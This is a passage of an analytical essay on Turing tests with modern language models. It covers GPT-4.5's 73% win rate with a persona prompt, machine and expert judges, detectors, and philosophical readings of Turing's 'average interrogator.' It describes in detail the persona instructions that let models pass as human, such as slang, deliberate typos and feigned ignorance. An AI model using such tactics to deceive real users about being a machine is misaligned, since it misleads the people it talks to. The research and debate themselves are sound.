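The machines were GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. Some of the language models had a persona prompt, meaning instructions that tell a model which human character to play and how to write. The win rates, with chance at 50%, were as follows:

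| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate near 50% is hard to interpret when there are few games. LLaMa with the persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates. That fits a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%, and if it were 36%, the students would have been right almost two times in three. GPT-4.5's result is clearer, because both groups of judges picked it over a real person significantly more often than chance.

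Turing predicted that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, and these judges were right only 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona. The judges as a whole were also right less than 70% of the time against GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without a persona, although the undergraduates alone scored slightly above 70% against both.

### What the persona prompt added

Every language model in the study was instructed to convince the judge that it was human. It also received the rules the human participants read, a description of the chat window, news from after its training ended, and common knowledge among the participants, such as the pay on Prolific or that term's psychology courses at UCSD. The persona prompt added a character, a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and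 seven models.

Jones and Bergen printed in full the best prompt from their 2023 test. It told GPT-4 to type mostly in lower case, misspell words as if in a hurry, answer in a word or two where possible, be bad at maths and admit to not knowing much. It also told the model not to try very hard to seem human. Under other prompts in the same test, GPT-4's pass rate was as low as 6%.

In the three-party test, the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both versions, so the prompt must have made the difference by changing how it behaved. Jones and Bergen argue that this is still a pass, because every program needs instructions and further training could build the same behaviour into the model. They seem right that the model passed, but it did not work out for itself how to seem human, even though it had been given that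 goal. Bergen likewise says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take" to do so.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a three-party test they ran in Finnish in May 2026. They described the experiment to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, asked it to suggest a prompt, and used the result to instruct it. The prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question, and avoids lists and constant friendly approval. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that Finnish judges would identify the machine, partly because language models are trained on much less Finnish than English. But of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

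With so few verdicts, a modest ability to spot the machine could easily have gone unnoticed. The software also had the model roughly match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each participant had to judge and answer questions at the same time, and the median judge asked only five questions. The Finnish result weakens the idea that a model needs a researcher to invent its character, but it is poor evidence about long interrogations.

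### What ELIZA was there to check

A machine can reach a 50% win rate because it resembles a person or because the judges aren't paying attention. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to tell these cases apart. If the judges had been choosing at random, ELIZA would have won about half its games. It won 23%, significantly less than half in both groups. The judges could therefore recognise at least a crude machine.

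This check is fairly easy to pass. Suppose every judge who chose ELIZA was guessing. Guesses are wrong only half the time, so they would have decided 46% of ELIZA's games, and its win rate would still have been well below chance. But guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's success, because guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, and GPT-4.5's was far above that.

Many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it didn't match their idea of a machine, not because they were guessing. One wrote "they were sarcastic", and another, "I don't think AI would be so rude". These judges were used to chatbots that answer promptly and politely, so a witness that kept turning their questions back on them seemed more like an annoyed stranger. Part of ELIZA's 23% score therefore comes from a reasonable but mistaken inference about modern machines, rather than from the ELIZA effect.

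The versions of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without a persona, also in the table, are a harder test of the judges than ELIZA. The undergraduates identified them correctly in almost three games in four, so they could evidently recognise a modern language model when it wasn't playing a character. The Prolific workers were right in only 58% of games against GPT-4.5 and 53% against LLaMa, neither significantly better than chance. Their verdicts on the persona versions are therefore weaker evidence about the machines than the undergraduates' verdicts.

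GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, even though GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs, so the judges weren't choosing the more capable witness.

### What the judges were looking for

These judges had an adversarial aim. They knew that exactly one of the two witnesses was a machine, their task was to find the human, and they could raise any topic and ask trick questions. They differed in this from the stranger who argued with MGonz and from the judges at the first Loebner contest. But they were students earning course credit and members of the public earning a fee, and nobody had chosen them for skill. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested the witness's knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's sample questions about chess and arithmetic do, in only 12%.

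The judges' reasons were mostly about manner. The largest group, 27%, concerned the witness's language, such as a typo or a more "humanly" choice of words. Another 23% concerned how the conversation went, for example a witness who kept avoiding questions or one chat that ran more smoothly. Many judges reported only a feeling, with remarks like "can just tell".

Some judges decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something they thought any AI would know. These verdicts were among the most accurate. Similar reasoning led to the mistake about Cynthia Clay in 1991, but it works better today because a language model has to hide most of what it knows to pass.

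Beliefs about machines can also be out of date. Sixteen of the Finnish judges knew colloquial Finnish very well but didn't know that a language model could write it. In 23 verdicts during their games, they treated colloquial spelling and grammar as a sign of a human. Segersven and Henttonen report that only two of those verdicts were right and 15 were wrong, because the player writing colloquially was usually the model.

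### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen ran another preregistered study to address the common objection that five-minute games are too short for an ordinary judge to identify the machine. In this study, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games of 15 minutes each. Each participant was the judge in two rounds and the human witness in two, and nobody could end a game early. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt.

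GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). The judges again did not reliably pick out the human when the machine had a persona. GPT-5's lead over the real people was barely statistically significant, and LLaMa's was not significant.

The extra time may have helped judges a little, though clearly not enough. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa had won 65% of the five-minute games and ELIZA 27%, and both did worse in the longer games. Either drop could be chance, but both are what we would expect if time helps judges. Judges who exchanged more messages within the 15 minutes were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer.

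Newer models are more capable than any of the language models in these studies, but they would not necessarily win more often. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but scored 59%, well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had scored with Prolific workers. The longer games may explain the difference, or GPT-5 may have been worse at playing this character, or the judges may have learned more about chatbots in the meantime. The study can't separate these explanations because the time limit, the model and the judges all changed at once.

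### More human than the humans

If GPT-4.5 were indistinguishable from a person, judges would pick it as the human in half its games. They picked it in 73%, so a judge who reasoned the same way but chose the other witness would have been right 73% of the time. The conversations must have contained plenty of evidence about which witness was the machine, but the judges mistook signs of the machine for signs of the human.

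Jones and Bergen think a machine can seem more human than an actual person. In their view, the judge compares each witness with a mental picture of how people and machines behave, and a machine can match the picture of a person better than a real person does. They add that any two humans would differ in how human they seem, so a machine that seems more human than most people need not be stranger than one that writes better poems than most people. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

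Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. When Turing wrote, intelligence was the hardest part of seeming human, which is why his examples involve sonnets and chess. Machines now do such things easily, so judges look for personality and tone instead. Jones and Bergen deny that the models win by tricks alone, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. This defence depends on the judges' skill. If they take slang and typos as signs of a human, a model prompted to use slang can beat a person who writes carefully.

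Another experiment measured how much evidence ordinary judges overlook. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. The judges held no conversation with either writer, and the models had no persona. Some judges had to pick out the machine's answer and others the human's. Their scores are given in d′, a measure of discrimination on which 0 is chance and higher is better. With GPT-4's answers, the judges scored 1.36 when looking for the machine and 1.10 when looking for the human. With GPT-5's, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. The lowest score came from judges trying to find the human in pairs with GPT-5, and finding the human is also the judge's task in a three-party Turing test.

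GPT-5's answers still differed from people's. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation could tell them apart with 92.5% accuracy, far better than the judges did. The model had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, and single written answers are very different from live chat. Still, Zhao and colleagues show that the judges had difficulty with GPT-5 mostly because they missed real differences.

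Jones and Bergen leave open whether more skilled judges would find such differences in conversation. They call for tests with experts in AI or psychology, to learn whether anyone can reliably tell people from machines. They also call for tests that offer judges incentives, let them practise with feedback, or last an hour or more. Their own study couldn't have identified an exceptional judge, because nobody judged more than four games. Someone who guesses every time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four right, so luck alone could produce about 18 perfect records among 284 judges.

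## Do better judges catch what ordinary judges miss?

Jones and Bergen kept the transcripts of their three-party games, so other judges can try the same cases. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues gave 557 of these games to a range of programs, leaving out the shortest conversations. For each game, a program read the questioner's conversations with a human witness and a machine witness and had to say which witness was human. The original questioners were right 54.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.4% for GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text.

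The programs could not ask questions and had only the replies that a student or paid volunteer had obtained in five minutes, mostly by making small talk. Those replies must have contained far more evidence than the students and volunteers could use.

### What the lay judges overlooked

The scores look quite different once the games are split by whether the machine had a persona prompt.

| Judge | All games | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
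|---|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |

Without a persona, the machines were easy for a strong judge to identify and moderately hard for a lay one. The persona prompt lowered Claude's accuracy by 37 percentage points and the human judges' by 29. In the persona games, Claude was no more accurate than someone reversing the human judges' verdicts would have been. Its advantage over the lay judges was that it didn't systematically prefer the machine's character to a real person, but it still chose wrongly in two games out of five.

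GPTZero did just as well whether or not the machine had a persona. It relies on how predictable each word is to a language model given the words before it, since model-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. The persona's slang, missing full stops and very short replies misled judges who looked at style, but apparently didn't remove this difference in predictability.

Part of GPTZero's score came from seeing two witnesses. When it had to label each witness separately, it was right 77.4% of the time. From that figure, the bell-curve calculation for paired witnesses predicts about 86% for a judge who sees both, close to GPTZero's actual 89.4%.

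But GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games against ELIZA, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. The failure makes sense because ELIZA's words all come from Weizenbaum or the judge, so they are statistically human writing, even though anyone following the conversation can see that ELIZA doesn't understand what the judge says.

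The table may not be a fair comparison of human and machine judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than all the machine witnesses and may have been trained on their output. Older models did badly as judges, with GPT-4 right 48% of the time and GPT-3.5 40%. All the persona games also used the same character, an introverted 19-year-old, so a judge who learned to recognise that character in one game could do so in the others. DistilBERT, a small language model, scored 78% after training on labelled transcripts from the same collection, about the same as Claude. A classifier that only weighted how often witnesses used each word scored 47%, so the clues went beyond word frequency.

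The human judges also had to think up questions, read two sets of replies and decide within five minutes. There is some evidence that more time would not have helped them. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, gave transcripts of Turing tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who had taken no part in the tests. Both the models and the human readers were less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations, and did worse than chance overall.

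### When chatbots ask the questions

News reports in October 2026 made machine judges look much worse. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported that seven chatbots had identified just three machines in 98 tests. *When machines judge humanness*, the study behind the reports, used seven language models as judges, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge made up its own questions.

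According to Müller's German news article *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (2026), the judge could put up to ten questions to a single witness, who was either one of 20 members of the research group or one of the seven models. Müller reports 238 tests rather than 98, but the two figures are compatible. If each of the seven judges questioned all 20 people, that would account for 140 tests and leave 98 with a machine.

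The judges caught 6.1% of the machine witnesses that were told only to hide what they were and seem human. They caught none of the others, which had detailed instructions to keep a consistent personality, vary their short answers and make occasional small mistakes.

On average, the judges gave the machines an 88% chance of being human and the real people 78%. A tendency to trust can't alone explain their near-zero detection rate, because they rated the machines as more likely to be human than the real people. The lay judges made the same mistake with GPT-4.5.

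The judges' questions are probably part of the reason they rarely caught the machines. They asked most often about feelings (14% of questions) and memories (13%), and the reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were an authentic personality and believable emotions. A language model can produce a touching childhood memory on request, while a researcher answering the tenth question of a session may not make the effort. When judges did catch a machine, the main clue was that its answers were too neatly structured and too similar to one another.

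Other experiments also found that chatbots were worse judges than people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and language models talked in groups and tried to tell which participants were human. The models were right 46.9% of the time, clearly worse than the people, and called too many machines human, even though the machines gave a fairly visible clue: their messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested judges on spoken dialogues. Human judges were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45%. The best of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several of the others classified most dialogues as human, and one had the opposite bias.

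People also tend to guess "human", though less strongly. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games but in 60% of games against a machine.

Claude did well on Jones and Bergen's transcripts, while the chatbot judges in the Paris study failed almost completely. One likely reason is that the Paris judges were older models. They date from about the same time as the machines they questioned, and even Claude Opus 4.1, which is newer than any of them but older than Opus 4.6, was right only 58–60% of the time on the transcripts. The format also matters, because a judge who must choose between two witnesses can't call both human. In addition, the questions on the transcripts came from people who were trying to catch a machine, and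 Hager and colleagues note that such transcripts may contain more useful evidence than ordinary conversations do.

Newer models can ask good questions. In the games that Mitropolsky and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4.6 questioned Qwen well enough to catch nearly all of its imitations. But Qwen was pretending to be Claude, and spotting an imitation of habits the judge shares is a different task from recognising a stranger as human.

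### Classifiers with training and people without it

The largest of these studies, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, covered 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 machine judges. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in October 2026 under a new title. The judges saw one response at a time and said whether a human or a machine had produced it. The six tasks included captioning a picture, naming the first word that comes to mind, and holding a conversation.

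In the conversation task, human judges recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones, or about 57% on average. The main machine judge was a support vector machine, a simple and fairly old kind of classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate two groups. It was given only single sentences, not the whole conversations that people saw, yet it recognised 65% of the human sentences and 67% of the machine ones. It outperformed people by a wider margin on picture captions, even though it wasn't given the pictures.

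The classifier and the human judges disagreed about which machine was hardest to detect. People found BlenderBot, an early chatbot, the most convincing. They called it human 67% of the time in conversations between two machines, compared with only 64% for people talking to people. The classifier found BlenderBot the easiest machine to detect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people were following the conversation and overlooking the statistical patterns in the sentences.

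However, the classifier had been trained on thousands of labelled answers, while most of the people had seen none. Zhang and colleagues therefore retrained it on the small number of examples that some human judges had received with feedback. With equal practice, people did better at captions, the classifier did better at word association, and the two did about equally well at conversation. When they tested the classifier on chatbots that were not in its training data, it did slightly worse than people at conversation. Its advantage came mostly from training on the same machines it was tested on.

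The same team also built a phone app for live three-party tests. Judges put their own questions to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and identified both correctly every time, even when the person tried to sound like a machine. This gives some support for letting judges ask questions, but the perfect score comes from only ten conversations, according to the Russian news report *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026). A judge who is right 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right.

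GPT-3.5 was also easy to identify, because it sometimes refused a question by replying that it was an artificial intelligence program. Its speed and the length of its messages were further clues. When the team used Meta's Llama 3 70B with its safeguards turned off, in 188 new trials with 28 people, the judges were no longer always right, but they improved as the number of exchanges increased. The Inverse Turing Bench transcripts showed no such simple trend, perhaps because most lay judges there used their extra turns for more small talk.

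### Knowing about machines and knowing how they write

Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts for the language tasks. The experts recognised machine answers more often than other people, but were no better at recognising human ones. Education and gender had no significant effect.

In Jones and Bergen's earlier work, judges who said they knew more about language models were more accurate. In the three-party study, neither knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy, which counts against the idea that an adversarial judge is simply a well-informed one. But the studies relied on self-reports, and someone can know how a language model works without knowing how to expose one in a five-minute chat.

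The judges' choice of conversation made more difference. Odd or unexpected remarks worked best in the three-party games, and small talk worked poorly. Small talk draws similar replies from everyone, and the persona prompt had prepared the machine for it. An unexpected remark forces both witnesses to improvise, so their replies are more likely to differ. But the judges chose their own remarks, and those who thought of odd ones may have been more perceptive anyway. If so, teaching the method to other judges would help less than it appeared to here.

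The best evidence for human expertise comes from reading rather than conversation. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or a language model had written each one. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

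Russell and colleagues began with five readers. Four of them rarely used language models, or never used them for writing. These four identified 57% of the machine articles but also mislabeled 52% of the human ones, which is barely better than chance. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and was almost perfect. The team then found four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did about as well. Together, the fifth reader and these four identified 93% of the machine articles in that batch and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones.

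None of the experts received training or feedback during the study. Their skill seems to have come from handling large amounts of machine prose in their own work, where they knew who had written what. They recognised formulaic structures, vaguely optimistic endings and particular words that models overused. The other readers took any fancy word as a sign of a machine, assumed neutral prose was artificial, and expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true. They were nearly as confident as the experts, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, against the experts' 4.4.

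The experts then judged four more batches, which included paraphrased articles and articles from OpenAI's o1-pro, a model none of them had seen before. In one batch, o1-pro also had instructions to write more like a human. The majority verdict of the five experts was wrong about only one article in 300.

That figure is for a panel, which can be much more accurate than its members. Averaged over all five batches, the individual experts were right about 91% of the time. If five people with that accuracy make independent mistakes, their majority vote will be right more than 99% of the time. Voting helps far less when people have almost no skill. With five independent readers at the inexperienced group's 52.5% accuracy, the majority vote would be right about 55% of the time.

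One of the five experts, Annotator 3, caught between 87% and 100% of the machine articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of those from o1-pro and none from the version instructed to sound human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four continued to do well, but an organiser who had hired only Annotator 3, based on the first three batches, would have had a very poor judge.

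Such readers might not do well in a live Turing test. An article gives them hundreds of words in the model's usual style. In Jones and Bergen's study, a typical machine witness sent about four replies, and the persona prompt asked for fewer than five words in most of them. A judge might therefore have only twenty words to go on, in the style of an unfamiliar character. But unlike someone reading an article, a judge can ask for more evidence.

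### Does practice, a tool or a shared hometown help most?

Practice with known examples has the best evidence behind it. It separates the experts from the other readers in Russell's study, and it explains most of the classifier's lead over people in Zhang's. But a short course isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues trained some human judges by telling them after each answer whether they were right. These judges' later scores rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Ordinary chatting doesn't seem to be enough either, since frequent chatbot users did no better in the three-party test. A person who edits machine prose for a living sees far more of it than either group, and has a reason to notice what is wrong with it.

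Writing down what experts know doesn't replace their experience. Russell and colleagues turned their experts' explanations into a guide and gave it to GPT-4o. In the simplest version of the test, the guide raised GPT-4o's detection rate for ordinary o1-pro articles from 57% to 80%, but GPT-4o also mislabeled more human-written articles as AI-generated. Of the o1-pro articles written to sound human, GPT-4o detected 7% without the guide and 3% with it.

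Detection software can outperform an experienced person when it has been trained on the output of similar machines. Pangram, a commercial detector, came close to the five-expert vote on the same articles. Not all detectors do this well. GPTZero, which did so well on the chat transcripts, caught only 47% of the o1-pro articles that had been made to sound human, and DetectGPT, an older detector that anyone can use, was right on only 46% of the transcripts. Detectors of this kind also can't come up with questions. The highest score on Jones and Bergen's games came from a program judging conversations in which people had asked the questions.

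The San Diego undergraduates, who shared a campus with their human witnesses, were better judges than the Prolific workers. Their shared background may have helped, because two people from the same place can talk about things an outsider wouldn't know. But the students may also have differed from the workers in age, motivation or familiarity with slang, so the difference can't all be attributed to the shared campus. Language models can also supply local knowledge easily. Hager and colleagues print a pair of transcripts in which a human and a machine both sound local, one recommending a hiking trail near San Diego and the other a taco restaurant there.

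In the Finnish test by Segersven and Henttonen, a shared language and culture gave the judges no clear advantage. Each judge gave a provisional verdict after every answer. Of the 178 verdicts during the games, 37% were right, 39% were wrong and 24% were undecided. Few judges were still undecided by the end, but the extra questions had led them to the wrong verdict about as often as to the right one.

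## Could average people be the right judges after all?

Experienced editors and trained software can identify machines that ordinary judges mistake for humans. This makes them better judges only if intelligence is a fact about the machine that some judges detect better than others. But the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that, for Turing, how a machine strikes ordinary people is part of what makes it intelligent. On this reading, an expert's verdict can't correct theirs.

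### Turing's "emotional concept"

Turing ended his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what an object does, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent. So one person may think a machine is intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. Turing then proposed "a little experiment on these lines", the chess game in which a poor player tries to tell a person from a paper machine.

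Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, takes "emotional" to mean what philosophers now call response-dependent. A concept is response-dependent if we can't say what falls under it without mentioning how people respond. The usual example is colour. On this account, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. A ripe tomato is still red when it looks almost black under green light, because the light isn't normal, and when some colour-blind people can't tell it from an unripe one, because their colour vision isn't normal. A physicist who measures the light coming off the tomato can explain why it looks red, but can't discover that it was never red, because colour in the ordinary sense isn't only a matter of wavelengths.

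Proudfoot then replaces the tomato with a computer. The normal conditions are those of the imitation game, and the normal person is Turing's average interrogator, who is not an expert on artificial intelligence. Her criterion is that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted computer-imitates-human game. "Unrestricted" means the judge can raise almost any subject. "In the actual world" excludes Block's lookup table, which nobody could build. The computer does well enough if it fools the judge at least as often as the man does in Turing's parlour game.

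An expert judge, like the physicist, answers a different question. An expert who identifies a program as a machine has learned something about it, but hasn't shown that it fails to seem intelligent to ordinary people.

If Proudfoot is right, it is a mistake to calculate how much a pass should raise our confidence that a machine is intelligent. That calculation assumes that intelligence is a hidden fact and that a pass is evidence for it. Proudfoot argued in her earlier article that if intelligence is an emotional concept, no such fact exists independently of observers.

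Her reading explains the odd design of Turing's game. If he had only wanted to test the machine's behaviour, he could have given it a set of problems, without a judge, a human rival or deception. Her reading also fits his treatment of free will. Turing answered the claim that machines can't originate anything by pointing out that they surprised him, and he thought a learning machine might surprise its teacher as a good pupil does. In both cases, he replaced a question about the machine with one about somebody's response to it.

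However, the teacher in that example complicates the case for an ordinary judge. Turing wanted a "highly competent schoolmaster" who had no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. A judge could likewise know nothing about how programs work and still be very good at questioning people.

Gonçalves has a simpler explanation for why Turing kept experts out. He thinks Turing expected them to be biased against machines. Once a machine can do a task, people tend to decide that the task never needed intelligence. After the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, Douglas Hofstadter remarked, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Gonçalves adds that with ordinary judges, a pass would signal a change in public opinion, which experts might be too close to the subject to notice.

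Bias against machines is a good reason not to ask experts whether a machine is intelligent, but not to exclude them from a three-party test, in which the judge only has to say which witness is human. An expert who thinks that no computer is intelligent still has to choose, and that opinion can affect the choice only after the expert has worked out which witness is the machine.

### A pass counts, but a failure doesn't

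The formula for colour works in both directions, so something that doesn't look red to normal people in daylight isn't red. Under Proudfoot's criterion for computers, passing is enough for intelligence, but a machine that fails may be intelligent too. She follows Turing here, since he accepted that an intelligent machine might do badly in his game.

Average judges can therefore show that a machine thinks, but never that it doesn't. If a machine passes with average judges and an expert later identifies it as a machine, the result still holds, because passing with average judges is a sufficient condition for thinking.

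GPT-4.5 is a hard case for this view. With its persona prompt, it won 73% of its three-party games. Jones and Bergen didn't run the parlour game to set a standard, but GPT-4.5 would fall short only if the man fooled judges more than 73% of the time. The man would succeed only half the time against a judge who guessed at random. In her 2024 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Proudfoot maintained that no reported test had met Turing's terms, but Jones and Bergen published their three-party results later. She might object to the five-minute limit, although she accepts that Turing never said how long the game should last.

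Taken literally, the criterion seems to imply that GPT-4.5 thinks when it plays an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The same model usually lost without the character, but the criterion implies nothing about that case, because failing the test proves nothing either way. The two results are consistent, but it is strange that instructions about slang and typing should decide whether we have established that a machine thinks.

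### Would ELIZA have been intelligent?

By this criterion, ELIZA isn't intelligent just because somebody takes it for a person. The vice president who argued with it wasn't playing the imitation game, and in Jones and Bergen's three-party test, judges usually picked the human witness over ELIZA as the person.

Gullible judges in a proper game are a harder case. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, uses this problem to argue against the view that Turing was testing behaviour. If the judge were only an instrument for measuring the machine, she argues, a gullible judge would be a very poor one. Her own account requires the judge to be normal, which is supposed to exclude individual quirks. On this account, one gullible judge does not settle whether a machine thinks, just as one colour-blind person does not settle what colour a tomato is.

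In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is the mean verdict of many judges rather than an individual. He traces the idea to the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who borrowed it from astronomy. Astronomers averaged repeated measurements of a star's position because each contained some error. Averaging works well when some errors are too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone makes. If most judges believe that a machine can't write slang, adding more judges will only measure the effect of that belief more precisely.

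Proudfoot also argues that the three-party game protects against anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that lack them. She points out that judges in the early Loebner contests were extremely suspicious and would rather mistake a person for a machine than the reverse. In the three-party game, the judge must pick one of the two witnesses as the human, so this suspicion can't favour either of them, though it may make the judge more careful.

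Her other, better point is that the judge questions both witnesses without knowing which is which, so over enough games a tendency to anthropomorphise should help both equally. Suppose the judge would rate the person's humanness at h and the machine's at m, but adds b to each. The judge then compares h + b with m + b, and b makes no difference. This is a good answer to concerns about the ELIZA effect, and it helps explain why ELIZA does so badly beside a real person.

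The game gives no such protection against mistaken beliefs about how people and machines behave. Suppose the judge adds c to the score of any witness who uses slang, and only the machine does. The judge now compares h with m + c, and picks the machine as the human whenever c is larger than h − m. Jones and Bergen's judges seem to have made this kind of mistake with GPT-4.5.

In an older dispute, Gonçalves objected that if only the judge's response matters, engineers should look for the easiest way to produce it. Proudfoot replied that there is no reason to expect a machine built only to deceive, for example with canned remarks, to do better than other machines. She is probably right about canned remarks, but giving GPT-4.5 a ready-made character doubled its win rate without making the model any more capable.

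A response-dependence theory also has to specify whose responses count as normal. People with ordinary eyesight mostly agree about red, but groups of judges can disagree about a machine. If a program had to be judged human in half its games to qualify, LLaMa with a persona prompt would have qualified with the Prolific workers but not with the San Diego students. The result could also change over time as people learn about machines, since many ordinary judges now talk to chatbots every day, which nobody did in 1950. A program that qualified in one decade could therefore fail in the next.

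Proudfoot doesn't think we can settle such disagreements by asking the public. The philosopher Shlomo Danziger reads Turing as holding that a machine is intelligent if human society would come to see it as intelligent. Proudfoot objects that Turing called it "absurd" to use a Gallup poll to answer whether machines can think, and that he often mocked popular opinions about machines. She thinks the ordinary person's response counts only under the conditions of the game.

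### Is intelligence like red or like water?

In *Deceptive Appearances*, Wheeler (2020) agrees with Proudfoot that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent. But he distinguishes two kinds of response-dependence and thinks she chose the wrong one.

In one kind, which Wheeler calls the transparency model, having a property is just producing the right response. Red is the standard example. In the other, the reference-fixing model, our responses only pick out a thing whose nature we may discover later. People first identified water as the clear, tasteless liquid that feels wet. They then found that it was H₂O, and its chemical composition now determines what counts as water. A liquid with a different composition wouldn't be water even if it looked and tasted the same.

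Proudfoot says it would be anachronistic to make Turing choose between an account of the concept and an account of the property, since his remarks suggest both. Wheeler replies that Proudfoot has already chosen, because she holds that no evidence about a machine's inner computation could be evidence that it is intelligent. That view makes sense if intelligence is like red, but not if it is like water.

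Wheeler thinks comparing intelligence to red gives the wrong account of experts. Turing believed that someone who denies a machine's intelligence merely because they understand how it works is making a mistake. Wheeler argues that, on the transparency model, such an expert's only mistake is not being average, or disagreeing with people who know less. If intelligence is instead like water, the expert can make an ordinary mistake about which kind of inner process amounts to intelligence.

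Wheeler also suspects that the account is circular. We can explain red in terms of sensations of red without circularity, because a sensation isn't itself a red thing. But judging whether something is intelligent takes intelligence, so an account of intelligence in terms of such judgments may assume what it sets out to explain. Wheeler calls this a threat rather than a refutation. It would be most serious for a definition of intelligence, but Proudfoot claims only a sufficient condition for intelligence in computers.

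Wheeler and Proudfoot differ most in practice over machines that pass the test but turn out to work in a disappointing way, such as by using a lookup table. Wheeler compares these machines to fool's gold. On his version, when a machine passes with average judges, we can provisionally call it intelligent because we presume it has the right sort of computation inside. If we open it up and find something else, we can withdraw the verdict. Wheeler could therefore exclude even a small lookup table, while Proudfoot can exclude one only because it is too big to build.

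Wheeler's version needs an equivalent of H₂O for intelligence, and nobody has found one. Because he leaves open what the right kind of computation might be, we could withdraw the verdict only in crude cases, such as a script like ELIZA's. It is also doubtful that Turing held this view. In the 1952 broadcast, Newman took the rules to mean that "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method. Proudfoot reports that Turing agreed, though Wheeler notes only that Turing didn't object. Turing also said in the broadcast that once we see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work", not as thinking. If he was right, people who looked inside a machine might stop calling it intelligent whatever they found.

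In 2022 Proudfoot promised a reply to Wheeler in a later paper. Her strongest claim is still the historical one, that Turing deliberately put the judge at the centre of his test and had a reason for wanting a non-expert. It doesn't follow that Turing was right about intelligence, and Wheeler calls it an open question whether any response-dependence theory of thought is correct. On Wheeler's view, average judges give the initial verdict, but only people who examine the mechanism can overrule it. An adversarial judge, however skilled, can't do so because they see only the conversation.

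### When ordinary people are the ones at risk

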